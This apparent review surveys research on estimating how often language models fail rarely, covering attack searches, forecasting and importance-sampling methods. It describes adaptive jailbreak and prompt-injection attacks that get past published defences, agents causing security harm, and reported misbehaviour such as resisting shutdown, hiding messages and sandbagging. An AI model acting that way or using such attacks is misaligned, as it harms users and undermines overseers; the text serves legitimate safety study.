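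The divergences use natural logarithms, and e²⁵ is about 72 billion. A reverse KL of 25 therefore means that a hit from the sampler is, on geometric average, about 72 billion times more common among the sampler's hits than among natural ones. A forward KL of 25 means that a natural hit is, on the same average, about 72 billion times rarer among the sampler's hits than among natural ones.

The responses clearly differ. In the natural examples, the model explains the phrase in the tone of a dictionary and happens to include the swear word. With the system prompt selected for realism, it rants at the user. Steering produces strings of broken words with some swearing.

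However, a divergence of 25 is less extreme per token than it sounds. Over a 50-token response, it averages 0.5 per token, or a factor of about 1.6 in probability. Modest changes in style can therefore add up to an enormous difference between whole responses. Longer responses also tend to have higher divergences, so 25 would be less extreme for a full page of text.

Even so, importance sampling with the system prompt selected for realism would need far more responses than random sampling. Random sampling would need about 1.8 million to find 100 examples of the swear word and estimate its probability to within about 10%. Importance sampling would need 280 billion to estimate it accurately, even though more than a quarter of them would contain the word.

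A system prompt can have both a high hit rate and a high divergence because the divergence compares only the responses that show the behavior. In one task, the model reviews *The Old Man and the Sea* and the target behavior is using em dashes. The prompt with the highest hit rate, 99%, tells the model to put dashes around section headings. Its reverse KL is 32.9 because the model hardly ever uses dashes that way on its own. A prompt that asks for dashes within normal prose has a hit rate of only 17% but a lower reverse KL of 16.0.

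This matters for attack searches because they usually keep whichever prompt succeeds most often. On a wider set of 108 tasks, choosing the system prompt by hit rate gave higher divergence in both directions than any other selection rule the researchers compared. But a high hit rate doesn't always make the responses unnatural. On the em-dash task, one training method had a hit rate of 95% and divergences of only 2.0 and 1.4.

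Xun and colleagues also used 960 draws from each sampler to estimate the behavior's probability. With the better system prompts, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget gave the best estimates, which were typically off by a factor of four. Estimates from samplers that needed more than 960 draws were mostly too low, which in a safety test would make a model look safer than it is.

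The benchmark is deliberately simple, and its results may not hold for every kind of failure. The researchers gave each method only a yes or no for each response, so methods that rely on graded scores might do better than the ones tested. But the methods that used little compute also had high divergences on two models with around 30 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two behaviors that a language model had to judge, which were encouraging the user to commit suicide and claiming to have a physical body.

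### Training a model to write varied, fluent prompts

PosteriorBench keeps the user's message fixed, whereas an attack search changes it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator language model to write prompts that make a target model produce a given response. They wanted the prompts to be readable and varied as well as effective.

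The training has three stages:

1. The researchers take prompts from a dataset and record the target's responses. They then train the investigator in reverse, to predict the prompt from the response.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for a desired response. The researchers compute how likely each one makes that response, and train the investigator to prefer the more effective prompts.
3. They repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts similar to those found in earlier rounds.

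The third stage is necessary because the investigator otherwise tends to use a single strategy, such as asking the target to repeat the desired response. The penalty makes it more likely to use others, such as writing the start of a text that the response would naturally continue.

If the three aims of effectiveness, fluency and variety have equal weight, the investigator tries to maximise the average of

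log Pr(y | x) + log Pr(x) − log π(x | y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the desired response and π is the investigator's distribution of prompts. Pr(y | x) is the probability that the target gives response y to prompt x, and Pr(x) is the probability it assigns to the prompt as text. By Bayes' rule, the average equals log Pr(y) minus the reverse KL divergence between the investigator's prompts and the prompts that naturally lead to y. A perfect investigator would therefore produce these prompts in their natural proportions.

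This comes closer to the goal than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, whose objective has no term for the probability of the input. But "natural" here means likely according to the target model, which may differ greatly from what users send. Reverse KL also only weakly penalizes the investigator for missing some kinds of failure. As in the example of the insults and false claims, missing half of the natural failures adds only 0.69 to the divergence. Li and colleagues gave variety extra weight to keep the investigator from settling on one strategy, which changes the distribution it is trained to match.

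The investigator had an attack success rate of 100% against Llama-3.1 8B on a subset of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and 98% against Llama-3.3 70B. In a separate test, it got the target to give false information 85% of the time. Like other attack success rates, these figures don't measure how often users write such prompts, even when the prompts are fluent.

### A lower bound on how often a prompt causes failure

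Transluce, the non-profit lab where several of these researchers work, later proposed the propensity bound (PRBO) in 2025. In its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce describes the PRBO as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

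The bound helps when a prompt causes failure so rarely that an agent would see no successes to learn from. For each prompt x, a proposal distribution q produces responses that show the behavior more readily than the target's own. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains, the agent's reward for a response y is

λ · score(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x),

where λ sets the weight of the score. The last two terms lower the reward if the target would be much less likely than q to give that response. The agent can therefore improve its prompts by making bad responses more likely, before the target has produced a single one by itself.

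The derivation is simplest when the score is just yes or no. By the importance sampling identity, the probability of failure on prompt x is

p(S | x) = q(S | x) · average over q's hits of [p(y | x) / q(y | x)].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

log p(S | x) ≥ log q(S | x) + average over q's hits of log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)].

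The tester can estimate every term on the right-hand side from samples. Xun and colleagues show that this side equals log p(S | x) minus the reverse KL divergence between q's hits and the natural failures on that prompt. The divergence is never negative, so the bound can't exceed log p(S | x), apart from sampling error. But the bound can be far below that value, and the tester can't tell how far without knowing the natural failures.

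In the "get sandbagged" task, the true probability is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. With the fine-tuned sampler, whose reverse KL is 4.3, the lower bound would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is 74 times lower than the true probability. With the system prompt selected for realism, the bound would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both lower bounds are correct, but someone who took the second as an estimate would think the behavior practically never happens.

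The bound also applies to one prompt at a time. Its average over the agent's prompts covers only those prompts, which the agent has learned to make as provocative as possible. If the average rises during training, the agent may have found more provocative prompts, or q's responses may have become more natural, even though the model and its users have not changed. To bound the failure rate in use, the tester would have to weight each prompt's bound by D(x), the probability that a user sends it.

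### Searches restricted to ordinary requests

Some searches go further and require every input to be a harmless request that a real user could plausibly make. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to computer-use agents, language models that operate a computer for a user. In one example, a user asks for a new account with limited access, and the agent changes a system-wide security setting, making every account easier to break into.

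Their program, AutoElicit, starts with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a public test of computer-use agents. For each task, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. The researchers call the proposed harm and the new wording together a seed perturbation. The program then repeatedly runs the agent, checks what it did and revises the instruction to make the harm more likely still, under rules that keep the wording realistic and harmless.

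The researchers made 361 seed perturbations, each of which contains a plausible harm and a wording meant to encourage it. AutoElicit got Claude 4.5 Haiku to behave harmfully for up to 72.5% of those that involved the operating system and 60.8% of those that involved several applications. These are percentages of seed perturbations, not of ordinary tasks or of the agent's attempts, and like any best-of-K figure they grow with the number of wordings AutoElicit tries.

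AutoElicit shows that agents can cause serious harm without an attacker or a strange prompt, which an attack search with gibberish suffixes can't show. People checked 117 of the successful instructions, and many of these also worked on other agents. But a realistic instruction can still be very rare. An agent might fail on a thousand plausible instructions that together make up one request in a billion, or on a single instruction that thousands of people send every day.

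One way to narrow this gap is to search for kinds of requests instead of individual ones. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of user queries that make a model violate a description of how it should behave. The categories are meant to be broad enough to occur in real use and narrow enough to cause violations reliably. A company could measure what share of its real conversations fall into such a category, which is practically impossible for a single long prompt. Multiplying that share by the model's failure rate on a random sample of those conversations would estimate the category's contribution to the overall failure rate. Adding up these contributions would still leave out failures in categories that the search didn't find.

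Different searches can also rank the same models differently on safety. *BLOOM-WILT* presents a method for finding realistic examples of rare misbehavior over several turns of conversation. The method beat an earlier automated one in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, and overturned the previous safety rankings of the models. The models had not changed, so at least one of the rankings must have partly reflected how well the search suited each model.

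### Why the worst result is usually exaggerated

A search that tries many prompts and reports the worst one has a further problem, even if every prompt is realistic. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, and the model fails on each of them exactly 1% of the time. The tester collects ten responses to each prompt. A given prompt produces at least two failures with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 · 0.01 · 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043,

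so about four of the 1,000 prompts will do so by luck. The worst prompt will show a failure rate of exactly 20% with probability 0.88, and 30% or more with probability 0.11. The tester would probably report a prompt that fails 20% of the time, although no such prompt exists.

The pooled data give the correct failure rate of 1%, since about 100 of the 10,000 responses are failures. The error comes from choosing a prompt because of its result and then using that same result to estimate its failure rate. Real prompts differ in their true failure rates, so the worst one found in a search usually has a higher true rate than average and an observed rate that chance has pushed higher still.

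As with any input that a search finds, the tester can correct this by measuring the chosen prompt on fresh responses. With 1,000 new responses, the prompt in the example would produce about ten failures, or 1%. Ten new responses wouldn't be enough, because 90% of the time they would include no failures. If the tester checks several prompts with fresh responses and again reports only the worst, the reported rate will again tend to be too high, though by less.

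PosteriorBench has this problem too, because some of its methods choose among up to 131,072 system prompts using 16 responses per prompt. Xun and colleagues test the chosen prompt on new responses to see whether it meets the required hit rate. If it fails, they test the next candidate, making the test stricter each time to keep the chance of wrongly accepting any candidate below 5%. They then draw another 1,024 responses for the final score.

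Sampling new responses to the chosen prompt corrects the estimate for that prompt only. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a tester also needs new inputs drawn from D, because the chosen prompt may not be typical of what users send.

### Comparing conditions after a search

Selection can also distort conclusions about why a model fails. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied what makes models act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. Their first tests typically produced no such behavior, so they had to change the tests until it appeared.

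Järviniemi and colleagues describe a mistake they call circular analysis. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and keep adjusting it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the model misbehaves less. The mistake is to conclude from this drop that the model was trying to protect itself. Almost any change would probably have lowered the result, because the researchers had stopped adjusting at a version where it was unusually high. If the prompt that showed 20% in the previous example had contained a threat, a new test without the threat would have shown about 1%, even if the threat had no effect.

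The tests varied 12 features of each scenario independently, such as whether the model faced a threat, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and the date. When the researchers adjusted a scenario, they tried the change on random combinations of these features instead of the combination most likely to cause misbehavior. They also picked the models for these trials at random, to avoid fitting the scenarios to one model's weaknesses.

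The final study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments. It measured how much each feature changed the odds of misbehavior, rather than how often misbehavior occurred. When giving the model a goal or making its goals conflict with people's had a clear effect, it was the expected one in 92% of cases, while the effects of threats were less consistent.

Järviniemi and colleagues believe their precautions make these comparisons reasonably sound, but they don't claim the results carry over to ordinary use. They designed the environments to bring out misbehavior, and some models wrote that they were being tested. A feature that doubles the odds of failure would raise a failure rate of 10% to about 18%, and a rate of one in a million to two in a million. The study doesn't establish which of these starting rates is closer to a deployed model's.

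## Forecasting studies: estimates built from samples instead of search

Naive sampling needs too many draws when failures are rare, so several groups have looked for ways to learn more from a modest sample. Their methods all rely on an assumption about the failures that the sample is too small to contain, for example that a trend in the data continues beyond it. An estimate's reliability depends on that assumption and on whether the researchers sampled prompts, responses to a single prompt, or both.

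### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues consider a developer who has a few hundred test queries and expects many thousands of the same kind after release. Because the test may produce no failures, the developer estimates each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled response to it is a failure, and studies how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

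The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of 10⁻²⁰ has a score of −3.8, 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.6, and 0.5 has a score of 0.4. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can go on rising without ever predicting a probability above 1. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Rank the test queries by score and keep the ten highest.
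2. For each of the ten, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S runs from 0.001 for the highest score to 0.01 for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

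The line implies that log p shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the worst in 100,000 about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

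The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel, whose upper tail produces the line in step 3. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, where a language model's loss falls as a power law as developers spend more computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a crude kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the method has to be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts.

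### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers split these queries into small sets to simulate a test and large sets to simulate a deployment. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

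Sampling enough responses to every query would have taken too much computation. In most experiments, the researchers instead measured the probability that the model would give one particular sentence containing the harmful information, or one key word within that sentence. A single run of the model is enough to calculate either probability.

They compared the Gumbel method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

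| Quantity | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (47) | 2.4 (235) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (19) | 2.5 (330) |

The most quoted result for worst-query risk is that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. This percentage is based on at most 76 forecasts, because the pool of 100,000 queries per topic allows only one such forecast for each topic and model. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. However, many of the true probabilities were tiny, and a developer may not care whether a query fails once in a trillion attempts or once in a quadrillion.

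The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel method's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by less than 0.1.

The behavior frequency forecasts are the closest to the developer's problem. They predict what share of queries will make the model produce the key word with a probability above a threshold such as 0.5, when none of the m test queries did so. The baseline was off by a factor of thousands on these forecasts, because a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes a very large error in how often queries cross a high threshold.

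A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm because a model can give the same information in many different wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 1,000 to 10,000 deployment queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of 3, for simply assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast exceeded 0.5 three times out of four.

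The researchers also tested the method on inputs that no attacker had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered multiple-choice questions under each one. One of the two options was always a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no system prompt in the test raised the probability above 0.5, but the advantage was smaller on those questions, with an error of 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

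### When the line breaks

A straight line fitted to the ten worst queries in a test can't predict a failure unrelated to them. Model A, from the beginning of this report, has an elicitation probability of 0.5 on one query and 0.00001 on the other 999. A random test of 500 queries misses the bad one 61% of the time. The ten highest scores are then identical, and the only reasonable forecast for a deployment of any size is 0.00001. A model with a hidden trigger phrase would behave similarly. The method works when queries range gradually from harmless to dangerous, so that the moderately bad ones help predict the worst.

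The forecast also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past traffic or a small trial release, which would help as long as users don't change their habits. They did not study distribution changes, and their simulated attackers never learned from a refusal. The forecasts are sensitive to chance because they depend on only ten queries.

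The experiments also don't show how accurate the line is at the scale of a real service. In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues describe using a few thousand queries to calculate the risk among millions. But their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, which they sampled with replacement from the pool of 100,000.

Even an accurate forecast applies only to queries like those in the pool, and in the main experiments every query was an attempt to obtain dangerous information. As with an attack benchmark, estimating a failure rate for all traffic would also require knowing what share of conversations contain such an attempt.

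The queries were independent draws from a fixed procedure, so a tester can estimate what would happen if the procedure ran a hundred times longer, which isn't possible with an optimised prompt. Jones and colleagues criticise optimisation both for finding failures too rare to arise in practice and for missing others. They say forecasting also relies on assumptions, though different ones, and they recommend weighing the two kinds of evidence together.

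Their last experiment uses forecasts to plan a search. A red team with a fixed budget can buy a few queries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or many more from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Over 223 settings, the forecasts correctly predicted which model would produce the worse query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Where the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

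### Sampling from a less safe copy

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling over responses. They keep the prompt fixed and use a copy of the model that they have made less safe as the proposal distribution.

They make the copy without training, by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They average the activations over 128 harmful prompts and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction that tracks refusal, and weakening the activations along it makes the model refuse less often. The copy then answers the prompt many times, and a judge marks the harmful responses. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original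 model divided by its probability under the copy.

Because that ratio is a product over all the tokens in the response, small differences build up quickly. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each token, the weight of a 200-token response changes by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A few responses with huge weights could then decide the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways:

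- The copy can write only the first few tokens and let the original model finish. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1.
- The copy's probabilities can be mixed with the original's at each token. If the mixture is half original, no token's ratio can exceed 2.

An automatic procedure tries different steering strengths, mixing proportions and switching points on a tenth of the queries. It picks the combination whose harmful responses best cover those of the original, measured by estimated forward KL divergence.

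The researchers checked the estimates on the same five models and 313 harmful requests as before. With 1,000 responses from the copy, most estimates agreed well with counts from 10,000 responses by the original. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. It also helped with harmless but leading questions that might prompt a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and the gain was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

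The counts used for checking are imprecise. A probability of 0.001 produces about ten harmful responses in 10,000, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also excluded requests with no harmful response in 10,000 (73% of requests for Phi-4). The evidence therefore supports the method down to about 10⁻⁴, but the much smaller values it sometimes returns remain unchecked.

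Angell and colleagues then moved from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. They took their estimates for the 7,725 rewordings by Grok-3 and used a random 30% of them to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of queries exceed τ, the probability that at least one of 100 new queries does so is 0.63. The predictions closely matched the results on the held-out queries. But the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests on both sides, so the held-out queries were new mainly in wording. The researchers say a valuable next step would be to model the harmless prompts users send and estimate frequencies from that distribution.

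### Failures that the copy doesn't share

The tester can also extrapolate from a less safe copy, without any weights. The tester blends the next-token scores of the copy and the original in different proportions and measures how often each blend fails. Failures become rarer as the original's share rises. If the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line, the tester can extend the line to estimate the failure rate of the pure original.

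In a hypothetical example, blends with 50%, 60% and 70% of the original fail on 20%, 2% and 0.2% of responses. Each additional 10 percentage points of the original divides the failure rate by ten, so extending the trend gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the original alone. A few thousand responses per blend would be enough to estimate the trend, whereas naive sampling would need about 50 million responses to see 100 failures. This shortcut works only if the trend continues across the range where the tester has no data, which no theorem guarantees.

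Both uses of a copy can give wrong estimates if the copy fails in different ways than the original. Suppose the original answers a harmful request with plain instructions once in a million responses, and with the same instructions inside a short story once in 100,000. The copy gives plain instructions nearly every time and almost never writes a story. As the tester adds more of the copy to the blend, only the plain instructions become more common. The line therefore gives an estimate of about one in a million, although the original fails 11 times as often. Importance sampling would usually give too low an estimate as well, as it does with any proposal distribution that almost never produces one kind of failure.

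*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage and treats it as the main difficulty in designing a proposal distribution. In PosteriorBench, the steered model failed in a very different style from the original, which is a reason to take the problem seriously. Angell and colleagues' mixing and switching keep the copy closer to the original, but they can't show that it covers all of the original's failures.

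*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also points out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to tune the copy, and these are hard to collect when failures are very rare. Its own method changes the model's weights instead. It trains the copy to produce the failure more often, using a smooth score in place of the yes-or-no judgement, and penalises the copy for drifting too far from the original. The penalty grows when a few samples start to dominate the weighted total.

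The method has the best evidence so far at very small probabilities. The researchers tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, choosing events whose true probability they could establish separately. For the simplest events, in which certain tokens appear in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling at probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even with training included. On GPT-2 Small, using 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. But the models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were much easier to define than a harmful answer.

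### Sampling only from the original model

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, a relative of multilevel splitting that comes from physics simulations. The original model writes all the text, so the method needs no altered copy. The program chooses which unfinished responses to sample more heavily.

Suppose the model begins 1,000 responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, the program sorts them into 990 that look harmless and ten that look as if they might turn harmful. It then replaces each group with 500 copies drawn at random from that group. The ten suspicious openings had a total weight of 0.01, so each of their 500 copies has a weight of 0.00002. The model then continues all 1,000 responses. If the program sorts only once, and 50 of the suspicious copies turn harmful while no others do, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 50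 × 0.00002, or 0.001. In a full run, the program repeats the sorting at later points and updates the weights each time.

The estimate is right on average no matter how the program sorts the responses, because each group's total weight stays the same. Bad sorting only makes individual estimates vary more. The method therefore relies on early signs of failure instead of observed failures. Liu and colleagues first look for these signs in the model's internal activations, then switch to a score for the text written so far.

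They tested the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, by estimating how often its stories turn toxic. For one prompt, a count over about a million stories gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, three selected versions of the method gave averages within 5% of this figure over 40 runs. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 35%. When the program sorted the openings at random, about 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

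The 5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the reference figure rests on only 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of about 28%. Single runs also varied widely. Even in the best version, their standard deviation was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself. Naive sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the method needed about half as many samples for the same precision. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method was less efficient than naive sampling on this prompt, although they found a 10- to 20-fold saving on their own tasks.

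Results on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B were similarly mixed. With 1,024 samples per run, the method's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26% in three categories of harm, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. In two of the categories, the true probability was around 3%, and estimates from naive sampling with the same number of samples would have varied no more from run to run. The method had a clear advantage only in the third category, illegal goods, where the probability was 0.25%.

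The strongest result for weighted ensemble sampling came from changing the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability of failure rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The error of Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3% to 58%, because its copy of the model had learned to produce only the more extreme stories. One version of weighted ensemble sampling had errors of 4% before the change and 1% after it. A developer who revises a safety policy could therefore still use the old samples.

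### Building a distribution of prompts

The last three methods hold the prompt fixed, so they leave out the input distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called RARETRAP that varies the prompt instead. In the main experiments, the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one response.

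The program needs a distribution of prompts that it can sample from and search. It starts with 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a second, smaller language model represents its tokens. The program replaces each point with the nearest token, joins the 40 tokens into a prompt and sends it to the model under test. Because small changes to the random numbers produce related prompts, multilevel splitting can move step by step towards worse responses. The tester needs only the responses, so the method also works on commercial models.

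The failures in this study are responses that run to at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which waste computing power. In one run on the model Nemotron-Nano-9B, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts drew responses longer than 637 tokens. Among new prompts from that group, a tenth drew responses longer than 1,267 tokens. Among prompts that passed this second threshold, 93% drew responses that reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.0093.

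This estimate took 2,800 prompts. Naive sampling with the same number would have found about 26 failures and given a relative standard error of about 20%, so splitting was hardly necessary. Splitting matters more for the rarest cases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the estimate was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,700 prompts and naive sampling would have found about one failure. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with naive sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs lay within the 95% interval from naive sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

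The study's most useful result is that changing the prompt distribution, by building the prompts with a different small model, changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Nemotron-Nano-9B produced overlong responses to 55% of prompts when it supplied the token space itself, but to 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B supplied it. Eshra and colleagues conclude that a new distribution changes "the quantity being measured", and that their figures are not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. The formula does not require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, so the prompts are very different from what users type. The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

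### What the estimates cover

The table compares the methods by what they sample and what they assume.

| Method | What varies | What replaces the missing failures | When the estimate goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Queries, and responses to each | A line through the ten worst queries continues | The worst queries are unlike the moderately bad ones, or users change |
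| Steered copy with weights (Angell and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt, with an extension to similar prompts | The copy produces all the main kinds of failure | The original fails in ways that the copy rarely does |
| Extrapolation from blends with a less safe copy | Responses to one prompt | The log of the failure rate falls in a straight line | The line bends, or the copy fails differently |
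| Retrained copy with weights (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) | Responses to one prompt | A smooth score leads training to the failures | The score leads to only some of them |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt | Unfinished responses show early signs of failure | The signs are weak, so single runs vary widely |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts, with one response to each | Worse responses lie close to moderately bad ones | Some failures have no such neighbours, or the prompts are unlike real ones |

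None of these studies drew its prompts from a real service's traffic. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closer because it counts failures in conversations that resemble real use, but like any direct count, it can't measure very rare failures. A developer could combine the two approaches by drawing queries from real traffic, estimating each one's elicitation probability with a less safe copy of the model, and averaging the results.

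Whether this beats naive sampling depends on how the failures are spread across queries. Suppose the developer divides a million responses among 1,000 queries. If the model fails half the time on one query in 10,000 and never on the rest, the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing every bad one, and the estimate would then be zero, however carefully the developer measured each query. One response to each of a million different queries would include about 50 failures. If the model instead fails on every query with probability 10⁻⁸, the million single responses would almost certainly include no failures, while a good copy could give a usable estimate from the first few queries.

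## Systems under real attack: when an attacker chooses the inputs

A failure rate averaged over past traffic is useful as long as future inputs resemble past ones. Attackers break this condition by choosing inputs because they make the model fail, trying again after a refusal, and perhaps telling other people what worked. (The forecasts from small samples assumed that attackers never learn from a refusal.) Security researchers therefore tend to measure the worst input when a system has determined attackers, and they use search to find it.

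### Why security researchers look for the worst input

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be judged by how it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They explain that in computer security, a defence counts as robust if the best human attackers can't reliably get past it. Formal definitions of security go further and cover every possible attacker within stated computational limits. Neither standard depends on how often inputs occur in ordinary use.

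An input's rarity also gives little protection once an attack is public. After someone posts a suffix online, anyone can paste it into a chat window, and its share of traffic then depends on how many people want the responses it elicits.

Some outcomes are so bad that one known route to them is reason enough to act. Suppose closing a route costs a developer $1 million, and the harm it could lead to would cost $100 billion. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance that someone uses it successfully is above one in 100,000. The developer can make this decision without a precise estimate, as long as it has some confidence that the chance is at least that high. That confidence is reasonable if the developer's own testers found the route in an afternoon.

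This reasoning justifies fixing the fault whether the chance of harm was one in 50,000 or one in two, so it provides no estimate of that chance.

### Adaptive attacks on 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while it works for a user. The original reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers usually test such defences with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets. They instead adapted their attacks to each defence, set no artificial limit on computing power and chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand.

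For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that rely on careful prompting, the attack success rate (ASR) was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with an adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%. The lowest ASR under adaptive search among the 12 defences was 71%, for a filter called PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues warn that the defences faced different benchmarks, so their figures aren't necessarily comparable.

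The original near-zero figures came from failed searches, which give no upper bound. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about tests in their own field, which can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The new figures mostly give the share of a benchmark's goals that a well-resourced search eventually reached, not the share of real attacks that would get through. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. If most of a service's attackers paste old prompts from the internet, the attack success rate it sees with a defence like MetaSecAlign may be closer to the 2% than to the 96%. That rate could rise once someone publishes a better prompt.

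More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on another defence, MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%.

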